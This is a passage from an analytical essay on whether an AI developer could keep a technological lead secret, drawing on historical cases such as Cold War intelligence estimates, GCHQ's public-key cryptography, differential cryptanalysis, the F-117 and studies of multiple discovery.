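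The Soviet Union was well ahead of the United States in this field, largely because President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. With no American rival trying to match it, h1 was close to zero, and only detection or disclosure could end the lead. Detection was difficult because a plant that grows dangerous bacteria for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. The 15 years are an upper limit for the lead in any particular weapon, since the programme needed time to develop each one. Some of Alibekov's more dramatic claims about what the programme achieved remain in dispute.

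The programme stayed secret longer than Grimes's formula for leaks would suggest. For a project with 30,000 insiders, even his lowest leak rate gives only a 17 per cent chance of 15 years without exposure. But most staff knew only their own part of the work, and few could leave the country.

### Iraq's unexpected route to a bomb

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites. Western governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, but commonly thought it was five to ten years away from one. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a programme with thousands of staff at both declared and undeclared sites. Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets, among other methods. The Americans had used this technique in the 1940s and abandoned it as inefficient, so few analysts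 expected anyone to revive it.

Later estimates of how close Iraq had come to a nuclear weapon generally range from one to three years. Judging by the midpoints of the two ranges, outsiders had been wrong by five or six years. They suspected the programme's purpose but missed one of its main methods and most of its scale, so they misjudged its pace. The underestimate of 1991 also made the overestimate of 2002 easier to believe, another case of analysts correcting too far.

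| Programme | What outsiders misjudged | Size of the error | Actual position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Pace and date | Almost 4 years | 4 years behind the United States |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1960s | Future scale | About 3 to more than 6 years | Ahead in missile numbers by 1971, in plain view |
| Soviet biological weapons, to 1989 | Scale | About 15 years of concealment | Ahead of the United States, which had stopped |
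| Iraqi nuclear programme, 1991 | Method, scale and pace | Perhaps 5 or 6 years | Decades behind the first nuclear powers |

Outsiders at least suspected that all four programmes existed. This is some evidence that large projects rarely stay entirely secret, though the table could not include a project that nobody ever discovered.

### How often the agencies were right

Alex Bollfrass, then a researcher at Harvard, compared how accurately American, British, West German and East German intelligence followed nuclear programmes during the Cold War, using the whole record and not just the famous surprises. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates.

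If that ratio applies to the American and British errors, fewer than one in ten of their estimates was too low and fewer than one in a hundred was too high. So someone who routinely claimed that a country was further along than these agencies thought would usually have been wrong.

An agency can be right most of the time and still fail to warn of important changes. Suppose it makes 100 estimates, and in 90 cases nothing important has changed since the previous one. An analyst who always repeats the last answer will be right 90 per cent of the time but miss every change. The estimates that matter most for detecting a secret lead are the few made just after a breakthrough.

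*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) examines whether American analysts could tell which countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Of almost 200 testable judgments made between 1957 and 1966, close to 80 per cent were correct. Miller counted a judgment as correct if it gave better than even odds to something that happened within the stated period, or worse than even odds to something that did not.

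Nearly all the improvement came within three years. According to the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, 39 per cent of the judgments were correct in 1957, 56 per cent in 1958 and 92 per cent in 1960. The rate was 81 per cent in 1961 and 85 per cent in 1963. Most of the early mistakes were false alarms. In the 1950s, the agencies wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to seven countries, including Canada, Sweden and Japan, at least twice each. The agencies were also overconfident in 1957 and 1958, when only six of the 14 judgments they expressed as certainties were correct, compared with 29 of 31 in the 1960s.

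Miller attributes the improvement to learning from these failures. Several other explanations held up less well when tested in the appendix. For example, the first spy satellites concentrated on different countries from those where the estimates improved, and President John F. Kennedy's interest came too late to explain the results for 1960. About a fifth of the judgments were too vague to score, but that share did not rise as accuracy improved, so the analysts had not become more accurate simply by making vaguer judgments.

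*Misunderestimation* (2006), an unpublished conference paper by Montgomery and Mount, reached the opposite conclusion from Bollfrass. It examined 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons, and found that the United States had overestimated their programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly. Montgomery and Mount attribute the errors mainly to political causes, and less to culture and organisation.

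### Judging progress and predicting intentions

American agencies have tended to predict that more countries would get the bomb than did, but they may still usually underestimate how far a particular programme has progressed. To predict which countries will build a bomb, analysts often start with what they can see, such as reactors and trained physicists. Many countries have these but few of them want nuclear weapons, so analysts who treat ability as a sign of intention will predict too many nuclear states. But a government that has decided to build a bomb hides part of the work, so analysts who judge its progress by the visible part will tend to underestimate it.

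This distinction accounts for Miller's early false alarms, but it doesn't fully reconcile Bollfrass with Montgomery and Mount. All the states in *Misunderestimation* had probably tried to build a bomb, so the overestimates cannot all come from suspecting countries that had no interest. The two studies may count differently. If a study counts each state once, a programme the agencies exaggerated in a few reports weighs as much as one they followed accurately for 20 years. Bollfrass's ten-to-one ratio also leaves out the years before the 1960s. His results are more relevant to where a rival stands today, but the ratio is too uncertain to treat as a general rule.

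### From a surprise to a lead in AI

A claim that an AI developer is secretly ahead is a judgment about present progress, and Bollfrass found underestimates more common in judgments of that kind. But outsiders usually underestimate a follower, and their error hides a lead only if it is larger than the distance they think the follower is behind. If they believe a developer is six months behind when it is two years ahead, they are wrong by two and a half years. Agencies assessing nuclear programmes made errors of that size, but those programmes took many years and sold no products that outsiders could test.

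The 1949 case suggests a more modest surprise. The Americans thought the Soviets were twice as far behind as they were. For most of 2026, the best Chinese AI models seemed to trail by five to eight months, so a similar mistake would mean that the real gap was about three or four months. The visible gaps among the leading American companies are already that short, so a small error could leave observers wrong about which company is ahead, though its hidden lead would also be small.

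Anyone who estimates a rival's progress from its chip supply could repeat the uranium error. A chip count sets an upper limit on what a developer can train only if the count is complete and the developer uses chips no more efficiently than the analyst assumes. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad can make the count too low, just as unknown deposits in the Urals made the uranium estimate too low. If a developer releases a model that seems beyond what its known chips could produce, analysts should reconsider their count before they look for reasons to discount the model. The model would not prove that hidden chips existed, because better methods or distillation could also account for it.

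The success rate of more than 90 per cent that Bollfrass found probably doesn't carry over to AI. He found that agencies judged large and complex nuclear programmes least accurately, and that collecting more information did not make up for the difficulty. Programmes that also produced nuclear energy or relied heavily on imports were harder to judge too. The leading AI projects are large, do commercial work alongside research, and often depend on chips made abroad. Strict IAEA inspections improved the estimates, even when inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites, but no international agency has comparable access to AI developers. Training a model also doesn't release debris that aircraft can collect, as a nuclear test can.

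In these respects AI is closer to the Soviet biological weapons programme, where civilian and military work looked alike and only a defector revealed the scale. But that programme had no American rival after 1969, while several AI developers are pursuing the same capabilities and usually match one another within months.

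## Finding out how long working technologies have been kept secret

Governments have sometimes had a working technology for years before outsiders learned of it. These cases are the best historical support for the strong form of the claim, but people often quote the wrong length of time from them. The lead and the secrecy both begin when the technology first works, but the lead ends when a rival or open researchers match it, and the secrecy ends when the public learns about it. An undisclosed lead can last no longer than the shorter of these two periods.

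| Technology | Worked | Matched | Revealed | Length of lead | Length of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography (Britain) | January 1970 | June 1976 | December 1997 | 6 years 5 months | 28 years |
| Practical public-key cipher (Britain) | November 1973 | April 1977 | December 1997 | 3 years 4 months | 24 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis (US) | By 1974 | 1990 | 1994 | About 16 years | About 20 years |
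| F-117 stealth aircraft (US) | October 1983, in service | 2017 | November 1988 | About 33 years | 5 years |
| Nuclear reactor (US) | December 1942 | December 1946 | August 1945 | 4 years | 2 years 8 months |
| Atomic bomb (US) | July 1945 | August 1949 | August 1945 | 4 years 1 month | 3 weeks |

An undisclosed lead lasts only until others catch up or learn of the technology. In cryptography, others caught up while the work was still secret, whereas the aircraft, the reactor and the bomb became known before others matched them. The longest undisclosed lead in the table is therefore about 16 years, even though the table includes periods of 28 and 33 years.

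### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Cryptographers used to take for granted that two people could not exchange secret messages unless they already shared a secret key, which determines how a cipher scrambles the text. Delivering keys safely was slow and expensive. Singh writes in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* that the US government transported tons of keys around the world every day.

James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He found a wartime Bell Telephone report on disguising speech by having the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper cannot subtract the noise without knowing exactly what it was. Ellis realised that the two sides need no shared secret if the recipient takes part in the encryption.

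Ellis (1970) proved in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* that this could also work for digital messages. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in an enormous table and openly sends the result, x. The sender uses x and a second table to scramble the message. Anyone who knows k can unscramble it with a third table. An eavesdropper with copies of all three tables would still have to search them entry by entry, taking up to 2^100 attempts for a 100-bit message. Nobody could build such tables, so Ellis had shown only that a solution might exist.

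GCHQ's mathematicians looked for a practical version for more than three years. Clifford Cocks found one overnight in 1973, within six weeks of joining the agency, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. In his method, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and publishes their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number M and calculates

C = M^N mod N

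where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. If P is 5 and Q is 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily turn 18 back into 2. An eavesdropper who knows only N has to find its prime factors, which takes far too long when the primes have hundreds of digits.

Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson invented a way for two people to create a shared secret key by exchanging messages in public. They agree openly on two numbers, x and q. One person chooses a secret number a and sends x^a mod q, and the other chooses b and sends x^b mod q. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret number, mod q, so both get x^(ab) mod q. An eavesdropper sees both messages but has no quick way to work out a or b.

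Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the general idea of public-key cryptography in June 1976 and published the same key exchange as Williamson's that November. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the cipher now called RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. Williamson wrote up his key exchange in August 1976, only three months before Diffie and Hellman published theirs, but Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that Williamson had the idea long before then, so his lead could have been more than two years.

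GCHQ had shared the work with allied agencies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA). Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* describes how the two agencies reacted to Diffie and Hellman. In July 1976 Ellis confirmed that their idea could work, but wrote that they had little notion of how to put it into practice. Diffie and Hellman found a method about a month later, so Ellis had misjudged how close they were, despite knowing more about the problem than almost anyone. In October an NSA memorandum concluded that the secret was out.

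GCHQ said nothing for another 21 years, although it had no lead left to protect. By 1982 Diffie had heard enough to visit Ellis and ask how he had invented the technique, but Ellis evaded the question. In 1987 GCHQ was about to announce that it had invented the technique first, but it became more cautious after a retired intelligence officer published an embarrassing memoir, *Spycatcher*. It released the papers in 1997, partly because Cocks was due to speak at a conference and expected awkward questions.

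This lead also gave GCHQ little practical advantage. The agency considered using Cocks's cipher but decided it was too demanding for the computers of the time. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the security expert Bruce Schneier concludes that the intelligence agencies found the mathematics but "never understood its significance". Three years and four months is the fairer measure of GCHQ's lead in capability, because Ellis's 1970 proof did not provide a way to encrypt anything.

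### Differential cryptanalysis

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became the US government's standard cipher in 1977. A team at IBM had designed it around 1974 with technical advice from the NSA. The government published the complete algorithm, but IBM kept the reasons for its design secret.

DES scrambles a block of 64 bits in 16 rounds. Each round combines part of the message with part of the key using exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The result goes through eight small tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four.

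An attacker who follows one message through the cipher soon gets lost, because unknown key bits enter at every round. Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages instead. If the messages are a and b, and the key is k, then

(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b

because the two copies of k cancel out. The S-boxes do change the difference, but they produce some differences more often than others. In one example, 32 pairs of inputs to an S-box share the same difference. If the 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would appear twice, but one of them appears eight times. The attacker can link such likely differences from round to round, encrypt a vast number of message pairs, and look for pairs that come out with the predicted difference. Those pairs reveal bits of the key.

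In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), one of IBM's DES designers, disclosed that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. They chose S-boxes in which, for any input difference, at most eight of the 32 possible input pairs produce the same output difference. A predicted pattern of differences therefore becomes at least four times less likely at each S-box it affects. As a result, the best version of the attack on DES needs more than 100 trillion messages, all chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the victim's machine. IBM kept the attack secret after discussions with the NSA, because it worked against many other ciphers and publishing it would have reduced the American advantage over other countries.

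Academics began to find the same ideas in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of them to break a Japanese cipher and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir started to investigate the technique. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir's papers soon followed. The lead therefore lasted at least 14 years if it ended when academics began this work, and about 16 if it ended with publication. It may have been longer, since Coppersmith does not report when the NSA first knew of the attack.

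Coppersmith had an interest in defending DES, because many people suspected IBM of staying silent to hide a deliberate weakness. But the S-boxes support his account. According to an encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL, they resist the attack much better than randomly chosen tables would. They had been public since the 1970s, so nobody could have changed them later to fit his account.

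The design of DES is the best evidence that a technical lead of more than a decade can stay hidden. IBM and the NSA kept their lead secret even though anyone could study DES. Some researchers worked out several of the design rules from its tables, but they could not tell what the rules were for because they did not know about the attack the rules guarded against.

### The F-117

A radar detects an aircraft by the part of its beam that bounces back. Lockheed built the F-117 out of flat panels angled to reflect most of the beam away from the radar. It also covered the aircraft in material that absorbed radar, hid the engine blades behind screens and mixed the hot exhaust with cooler air. On radar the aircraft looked smaller than a marble, according to Airman Magazine's *Airframe*. A prototype flew in December 1977, and the F-117 in June 1981.

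Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) describes how the US Air Force hid the F-117 stealth fighter. The programme cost $6.56 billion for 59 aircraft, and about 2,500 military staff and 1,000 civilians worked on it at a remote base in Nevada. Those who lived near Las Vegas flew in each week on a chartered airliner and could not tell their families where they had been. New aircraft arrived at night inside a cargo plane, and pilots trained only after dark.

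The Air Force hid how the F-117 evaded radar much better than it hid the existence of a stealth aircraft. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States could build aircraft that radar would struggle to detect. The National Interest's *F-117 Nighthawk* recounts years of press speculation that peaked when one of the aircraft crashed in California in July 1986. A toy company even sold a model of the supposed stealth fighter, but the model had smooth curves instead of the real aircraft's flat panels. When the Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 in November 1988, it released one photograph, taken from an angle that hid much of the shape. Aviation Week's *From The Archives* describes the telephoto picture that the magazine used to reveal the full outline five months later.

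Disclosure did not help rivals catch up quickly. The first foreign stealth fighter to enter service was China's J-20, in 2017. This is only a rough date for when a rival caught up, because the J-20 is a different kind of aircraft and the Soviet Union, the obvious competitor, collapsed in 1991. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had openly published much of the mathematics in 1962, and Lockheed's engineers used it, so a lack of theory did not hold rivals back. They also needed the computing, materials, factories and money to turn the theory into an aircraft.

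The F-117's undisclosed lead was about five years if we count from its entry into service, or less than three if we count from the prototype and accept Brown's announcement as disclosure.

### A secret from the public but not from Stalin

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Most of them built or ran plants without knowing what the plants were for. The project hid two ways of making the explosive material, which were separating a rare form of uranium from the common one and producing plutonium in a reactor. It also hid the design of the plutonium bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction begins.

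The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the American public until the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president that April. The bomb's first successful test came just three weeks before Hiroshima, so most of the secrecy covered a project that had not yet succeeded. The nuclear reactor is a better example of a working technology kept secret. The first one ran in December 1942, and the public did not hear of it for 32 months.

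The Soviet government knew far more about the atomic bomb than the American public did. In the autumn of 1941, before the Manhattan Project began, its agents obtained a British report on whether a bomb was feasible. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Joseph Stalin that they must be working on it in secret. Flyorov's inference from silence was sounder than the American one about Germany, because he relied on a sudden change in what scientists published. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. When Truman hinted at a powerful new weapon the following month, Stalin already knew about it.

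The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. They still had to obtain uranium and build factories, so the United States kept its lead after losing the secret. The United States did not know how much had been stolen until the spy Klaus Fuchs confessed in January 1950, which shows that the holder of a secret may be wrong about how well it has kept it.

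### Bostrom's table of lags

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recorded when countries first had each of six strategic technologies and calculated the gap between the first country and the second.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
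| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The median gap is 20 months and the average about 26. Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of such projects. He notes that the follower often had help from spies and published information. Lags have shrunk over the centuries. China, for example, kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, partly by executing anyone who revealed the technique.

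Bostrom doubts that lags will shrink to nothing. Some projects have better staff or luckier ideas, and a rival that has chosen the wrong approach may need many months to change course even if it can watch the leader closely. A follower that falls too far behind may also lose the ability to use the leader's advances, so a large lead can be easier to keep than a small one. He thinks mathematical discoveries such as GCHQ's, which need no new factories, may resemble AI more closely than missiles do.

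The gaps depend heavily on what counts as having the technology. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in August 1953, nine months after the first American fusion bomb. Bostrom's gap of 36 months fits the Soviet test of a more powerful two-stage bomb in November 1955. His missile dates appear to count the first missiles ready for use. If first tests are counted instead, the Soviet Union was ahead, because it flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957. A claim about an AI lead is similarly ambiguous unless it specifies whether a rival must match a demonstration or a reliable system.

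Most of the leads in Bostrom's figures were public, and they come from races in which both superpowers were spending heavily. The figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how long a determined rival takes to catch up, but they may understate the lag when a rival does not know it is behind.

### What the long secrets have in common

Differential cryptanalysis and the F-117 are the two longest undisclosed leads in the first table, measured in years of working use. These two cases and GCHQ's cipher suggest several conditions that help a lead stay hidden. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

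Few people knew the cryptographic secrets. Ellis's problem passed through a small group of mathematicians, and Coppersmith names ten developers of DES. The F-117 and the Manhattan Project had thousands of staff, and their secrets lasted less time or leaked more. An AI company cannot keep a model's existence to a small group if its staff use the model every day, as Anthropic's did with Model 2. How the company trained the model is easier to keep secret, because perhaps only a few dozen people understand the crucial step.

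GCHQ and Lockheed also had no need to find customers. GCHQ was publicly funded, and Lockheed had a single buyer that wanted secrecy. AI companies have to attract customers and investors to pay for their chips. IBM is a partial exception, because it let anyone use DES while hiding what it knew. But users could not tell from the cipher's output which unknown attacks it would resist. Customers of an AI company can test a new model's abilities on the day it goes on sale, so the company can hide its methods but not the capability, unless it sells a weaker model.

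The lack of outside competition probably mattered most. Cocks recalls that very few people outside governments worked on cryptography in 1973. A handful of academics later took up the problem and had matched all of GCHQ's practical work by April 1977. A lead of 16 years corresponds to a hazard rate, h1, of about 0.06 matches by a rival per year. One case is too few to estimate this rate reliably, but the gaps between leading American AI companies imply a rate of three or four per year, about 50 times as high.

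Finally, some technologies can be useful without revealing that they exist. A government can learn a great deal by reading another's messages without being noticed. Singh recounts that the British government seems to have concealed Charles Babbage's breaking of the Vigenère cipher so that it could read enemy messages in the Crimean War. Britain also hid its success against the German Enigma cipher from its Soviet ally, and from the public until the 1970s. The F-117 could train at night, and it first saw combat after the Pentagon had acknowledged it. An atomic bomb, by contrast, cannot be used in war even once without revealing that it exists.

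AI can fall at either end of this range. Outsiders might see very little if a company used a model only for its own research, or if a government used one to sort intercepted messages. Using a model to break into other organisations' computers leaves traces, and publishing a proof produced by a model reveals the capability immediately.

A well-funded developer could therefore meet several of these conditions by forgoing sales, restricting its training methods to a few people and choosing uses that outsiders are unlikely to notice. It would still face many strong competitors, unlike IBM or GCHQ in the early 1970s, so a 16-year lead is a poor model for frontier AI as a whole. It is a better model for a single training technique that rivals have overlooked, since the technique's benefits may be hard to distinguish from those of more compute or better data.

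### Is the NSA decades ahead in cryptography?

In the known cases, secret cryptography research was less than 20 years ahead of public research. The lead in differential cryptanalysis was about 16 years, and GCHQ's lead with a practical public-key cipher was less than four. People who suspect that a government has secret AI often point to the NSA, which they say is 20 or 30 years ahead in cryptography. Bobby Ray Inman, who became NSA director in 1977, said the NSA had discovered public-key cryptography before academics did, but nobody has produced documents that confirm it.

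People who repeat the saying may be confusing how long a technology stays secret with how long its owners stay ahead. GCHQ's papers stayed secret for 24 to 28 years and IBM's design rules for about 20, which is close to the lead usually claimed. But outsiders had caught up long before these disclosures. Dating the end of a lead from the official announcement makes the agencies look far more advanced than they were.

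Bomgardner quotes an NSA mathematician, Robert Kibler, who warned in 1979 that the agency's technical advantage would "certainly be eroded" as others discovered what it knew. Kibler added "as we suppose" to his remark that only the agency had known these ideas, so he was not sure the lead was real. The closed agencies had also missed some ideas. Ellis admits that nobody inside had anticipated the knapsack cipher, an early public-key scheme by Ralph Merkle and Hellman, though it turned out to be weak.

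A later case suggests a shorter lead. In 1993 the US government adopted a hash function designed by the NSA, which condenses any file into a short fingerprint. In 1995 the government replaced it with a slightly altered version because the NSA had found a flaw, which the agency did not describe. In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that worked on the original but not on the new version. If their attack exploited the flaw the NSA had found, the agency's lead was three to five years.

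Cocks's career also suggests that academic work is useful to secret agencies. He learned of RSA from a magazine article, and as GCHQ's chief mathematician he pushed for closer links with universities because the agency needed fresh ideas. The NSA may well have been more than a decade ahead in some techniques in the 1970s. There is no public evidence of a general lead of 20 or 30 years today, although there would be none if such a lead had been successfully kept secret.

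### The secrets that nobody can count

The table includes only secrets that eventually came out. The holdback table for AI models has the same defect, but declassification makes it worse here. Ellis explains that agencies normally release cryptographic secrets only after showing that nobody would benefit from keeping them longer. If agencies follow that rule, the public record will consist almost entirely of leads that have already ended.

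As with the holdbacks, older cases are less affected, since a secret that began in 1974 has had more than 50 years to emerge. Nobody has found a 30-year lead from the early 1970s in these fields, which is some evidence that such leads were rare. The lack of known long leads from the past decade is very little evidence that they were rare in that period. Weapons are easier to judge than mathematics, because governments usually test or use weapons eventually, while a mathematical discovery that outsiders have never made could stay hidden indefinitely.

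There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Historians remember GCHQ's work because it was important and stayed secret for a long time. They have much less reason to write about a classified result that academics published a month later, or a secret project that produced nothing. They would tell almost the same stories whether GCHQ and the NSA held long leads in two of ten discoveries they made in the 1970s or in two of a thousand. The cases therefore show that long undisclosed leads are possible, but not what share of secret discoveries produce them.

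A historian could remove part of this bias by starting with important discoveries in the open literature, waiting several decades, and checking how many of them an agency had made first. GCHQ had anticipated two of the three early public-key schemes that Ellis discusses, one by about three years and the other by between three months and nearly three years. Three schemes from a single field are far too few to estimate a general rate, and the method still leaves out anything the open world has not yet discovered.

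## Estimating how soon someone else makes the same discovery

Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published their cipher more than three years after Clifford Cocks had invented it in secret, without knowing of his work. Sociologists call a discovery a multiple if two or more people or teams make it independently, and a singleton if it is made only once. If most important discoveries are multiples, a developer that keeps an important discovery secret should expect someone else to make it too, and the hazard rate h1 measures how soon. No study of multiples was designed to answer questions about secrecy, but these studies come closest to measuring h1 across many fields.

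### Merton's claim

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples, which are discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person. According to *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024), they compiled the list from histories of mathematics, the sciences and mechanical invention. Familiar examples include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed separately, and the theory of natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace both proposed. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

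The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, with a collection of 264 cases. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his view that singletons are the cases that need a special explanation, and that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, many singletons would have become multiples if the first announcement had not led everyone else who was close to the result to stop working on it. Merton supported this by pointing out that scientists often worry about being first. The historian Brooke counts this among the more plausible arguments for the claim, but scientists' fear of being beaten is weak evidence of how often it happens.

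Merton also discussed the physicist Henry Cavendish, whose case is closer to that of someone holding a secret because he left many of his results unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries independently. Cavendish found the law of electric force about 12 years before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, and a version of Ohm's law more than 40 years before Georg Ohm, so the time to rediscovery varied widely even for one man's work in a single field.

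Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". His reason was that historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed. He warned that if fewer people work on a problem, its solution within a given period may become "anything but inevitable".

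### What the lists leave out

Like the known cases of secret technology, a list of discoveries that more than one person made independently cannot give a rate, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made.

The lists also depend on how loosely their compilers describe a discovery. Newton and Leibniz both invented "the calculus", but they used different notation and did not prove all the same results. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) objects that Merton's hypothesis begs questions, and suggests studying individual theorems instead. But a loose match may be enough to end a lead in capability. For example, a rival's telephone ends the lead if people can talk over it, even if it works differently inside. Estimating how long a method will stay secret requires a stricter match, because a rival can reach the same capability without finding the same method.

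Apparent multiple discoveries may not be independent either. *The physicists philosophy of physics* describes how half-formed ideas spread as gossip until they reach someone ready to act on them. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter gives the plainer example of Thomas Hancock, who developed a process for hardening rubber after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Secrecy would have kept Hancock from getting the sample, but it might not have stopped the gossip.

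In most of the 148 cases, the duplicate discoveries fell within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, but a decade is too coarse for judging a lead of two years. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner found in the 1980s that the time between duplicates had become shorter over the centuries, and they linked this to better communication. Rediscovery may not have become faster, though, because when news travels quickly, people who would have needed ten more years hear of the discovery and give up, so only the quick duplicates are recorded. Recorded gaps therefore tend to understate how long a discovery would stay unmatched if its owner kept it secret.

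### How much is luck

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that chance could produce as many multiples as the lists contain. Suppose that researchers come upon a possible discovery independently and at random, and that on average μ of them do so. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, then gives the chance of exactly k discoverers as

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

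If μ is 0.9, nobody makes the discovery in 41 per cent of cases, one person makes it in 37 per cent, two people in 16 per cent, and three or more in 6 per cent. About two-fifths of possible discoveries therefore go unmade, even though 38 per cent of those that are made are multiples, a share that looks like strong support for Merton.

Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a summary of his own papers, that this distribution predicted almost all the variation in the number of discoverers in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. In 1979 he compared chance, individual genius and the spirit of the age as explanations, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance did best, followed by the spirit of the age. He concluded that many possible discoveries fail to be made and that progress is largely indeterminate.

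The good fit does not prove that researchers work independently, because models in which news of a success stops other people from trying can produce the same distribution. Those models imply different numbers of unmade discoveries, so the lists alone cannot show how likely it is that no one else would have made a secret discovery.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, disagree with Simonton about the distribution. They examined Merton's list, a larger list of Simonton's with 1,434 multiples, 880 cases from protein research and 624 they found in a database of 40 million papers. In all four, a few discoveries had far more discoverers than a single Poisson distribution predicts. This would be expected if μ varied, with many people working on some discoveries and almost nobody working on others. An average rate would then be a poor guide to any particular secret.

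The newest of the four sets of multiples is the least reliable. Li and colleagues start from papers that later researchers cite instead of the earlier work those papers build on. If two such papers displace the same earlier paper, Li and colleagues treat them as versions of one discovery. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that a single missing citation can move the index behind this method from one end of its scale to the other. Li and colleagues also count Rosalind Franklin's work on the structure of DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, although Watson had seen one of her X-ray photographs.

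### Attempts to measure a rate

To find the rate of independent discovery, researchers have to start with all the work in a field and count how much of it somebody else duplicated. Clancy brings together several attempts to do this in *How common is independent discovery?*

In 1966, Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever published their results before they did. Sixty-three per cent said this had happened at least once, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance of it happening over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. At that rate, a scientist would have a 63 per cent chance of being beaten to publication at least once in about 40 projects.

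Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, from biologists who work out the three-dimensional structure of proteins. These biologists normally deposit a finished structure in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until they publish. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had finished closely related work without reading each other's papers. This happened to 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. The figure leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything.

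Deryc Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011. Of the 3,488 words that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6 per cent) had entered the field through more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks 2 or 3 per cent is more plausible. Borrowing a term from another field is also a rather modest discovery.

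Michaël Bikard looked for "paper twins", pairs of papers that other scientists repeatedly cite together in the same set of brackets. He found 10,927 pairs among the 29.3 million medical and biological papers in PubMed, or about 0.04 pairs per 100 papers. Most papers could never have qualified, because the method needs enough citations and the full text of several papers that cite both twins. If only one paper in 100 could qualify, the rate would be nearly 4 pairs per 100 eligible papers. Bikard told INSEAD Knowledge that some of the twins are more alike than others.

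Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office decided who was first in a procedure called an interference. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds counted 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides this by about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period and gets 0.02 per cent.

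Clancy also roughly estimates how often inventions are reinvented over a longer period. Examiners cited about 14 per cent of a large sample of patents as grounds for rejecting a later application within roughly a decade. At most 57 per cent of such rejections seem to have ended the application, so perhaps 8 per cent of the inventions had a true duplicate. Clancy puts little weight on this number, because some of the later applicants may have been copying, and some people who could have reinvented something may have found the patent and stopped.

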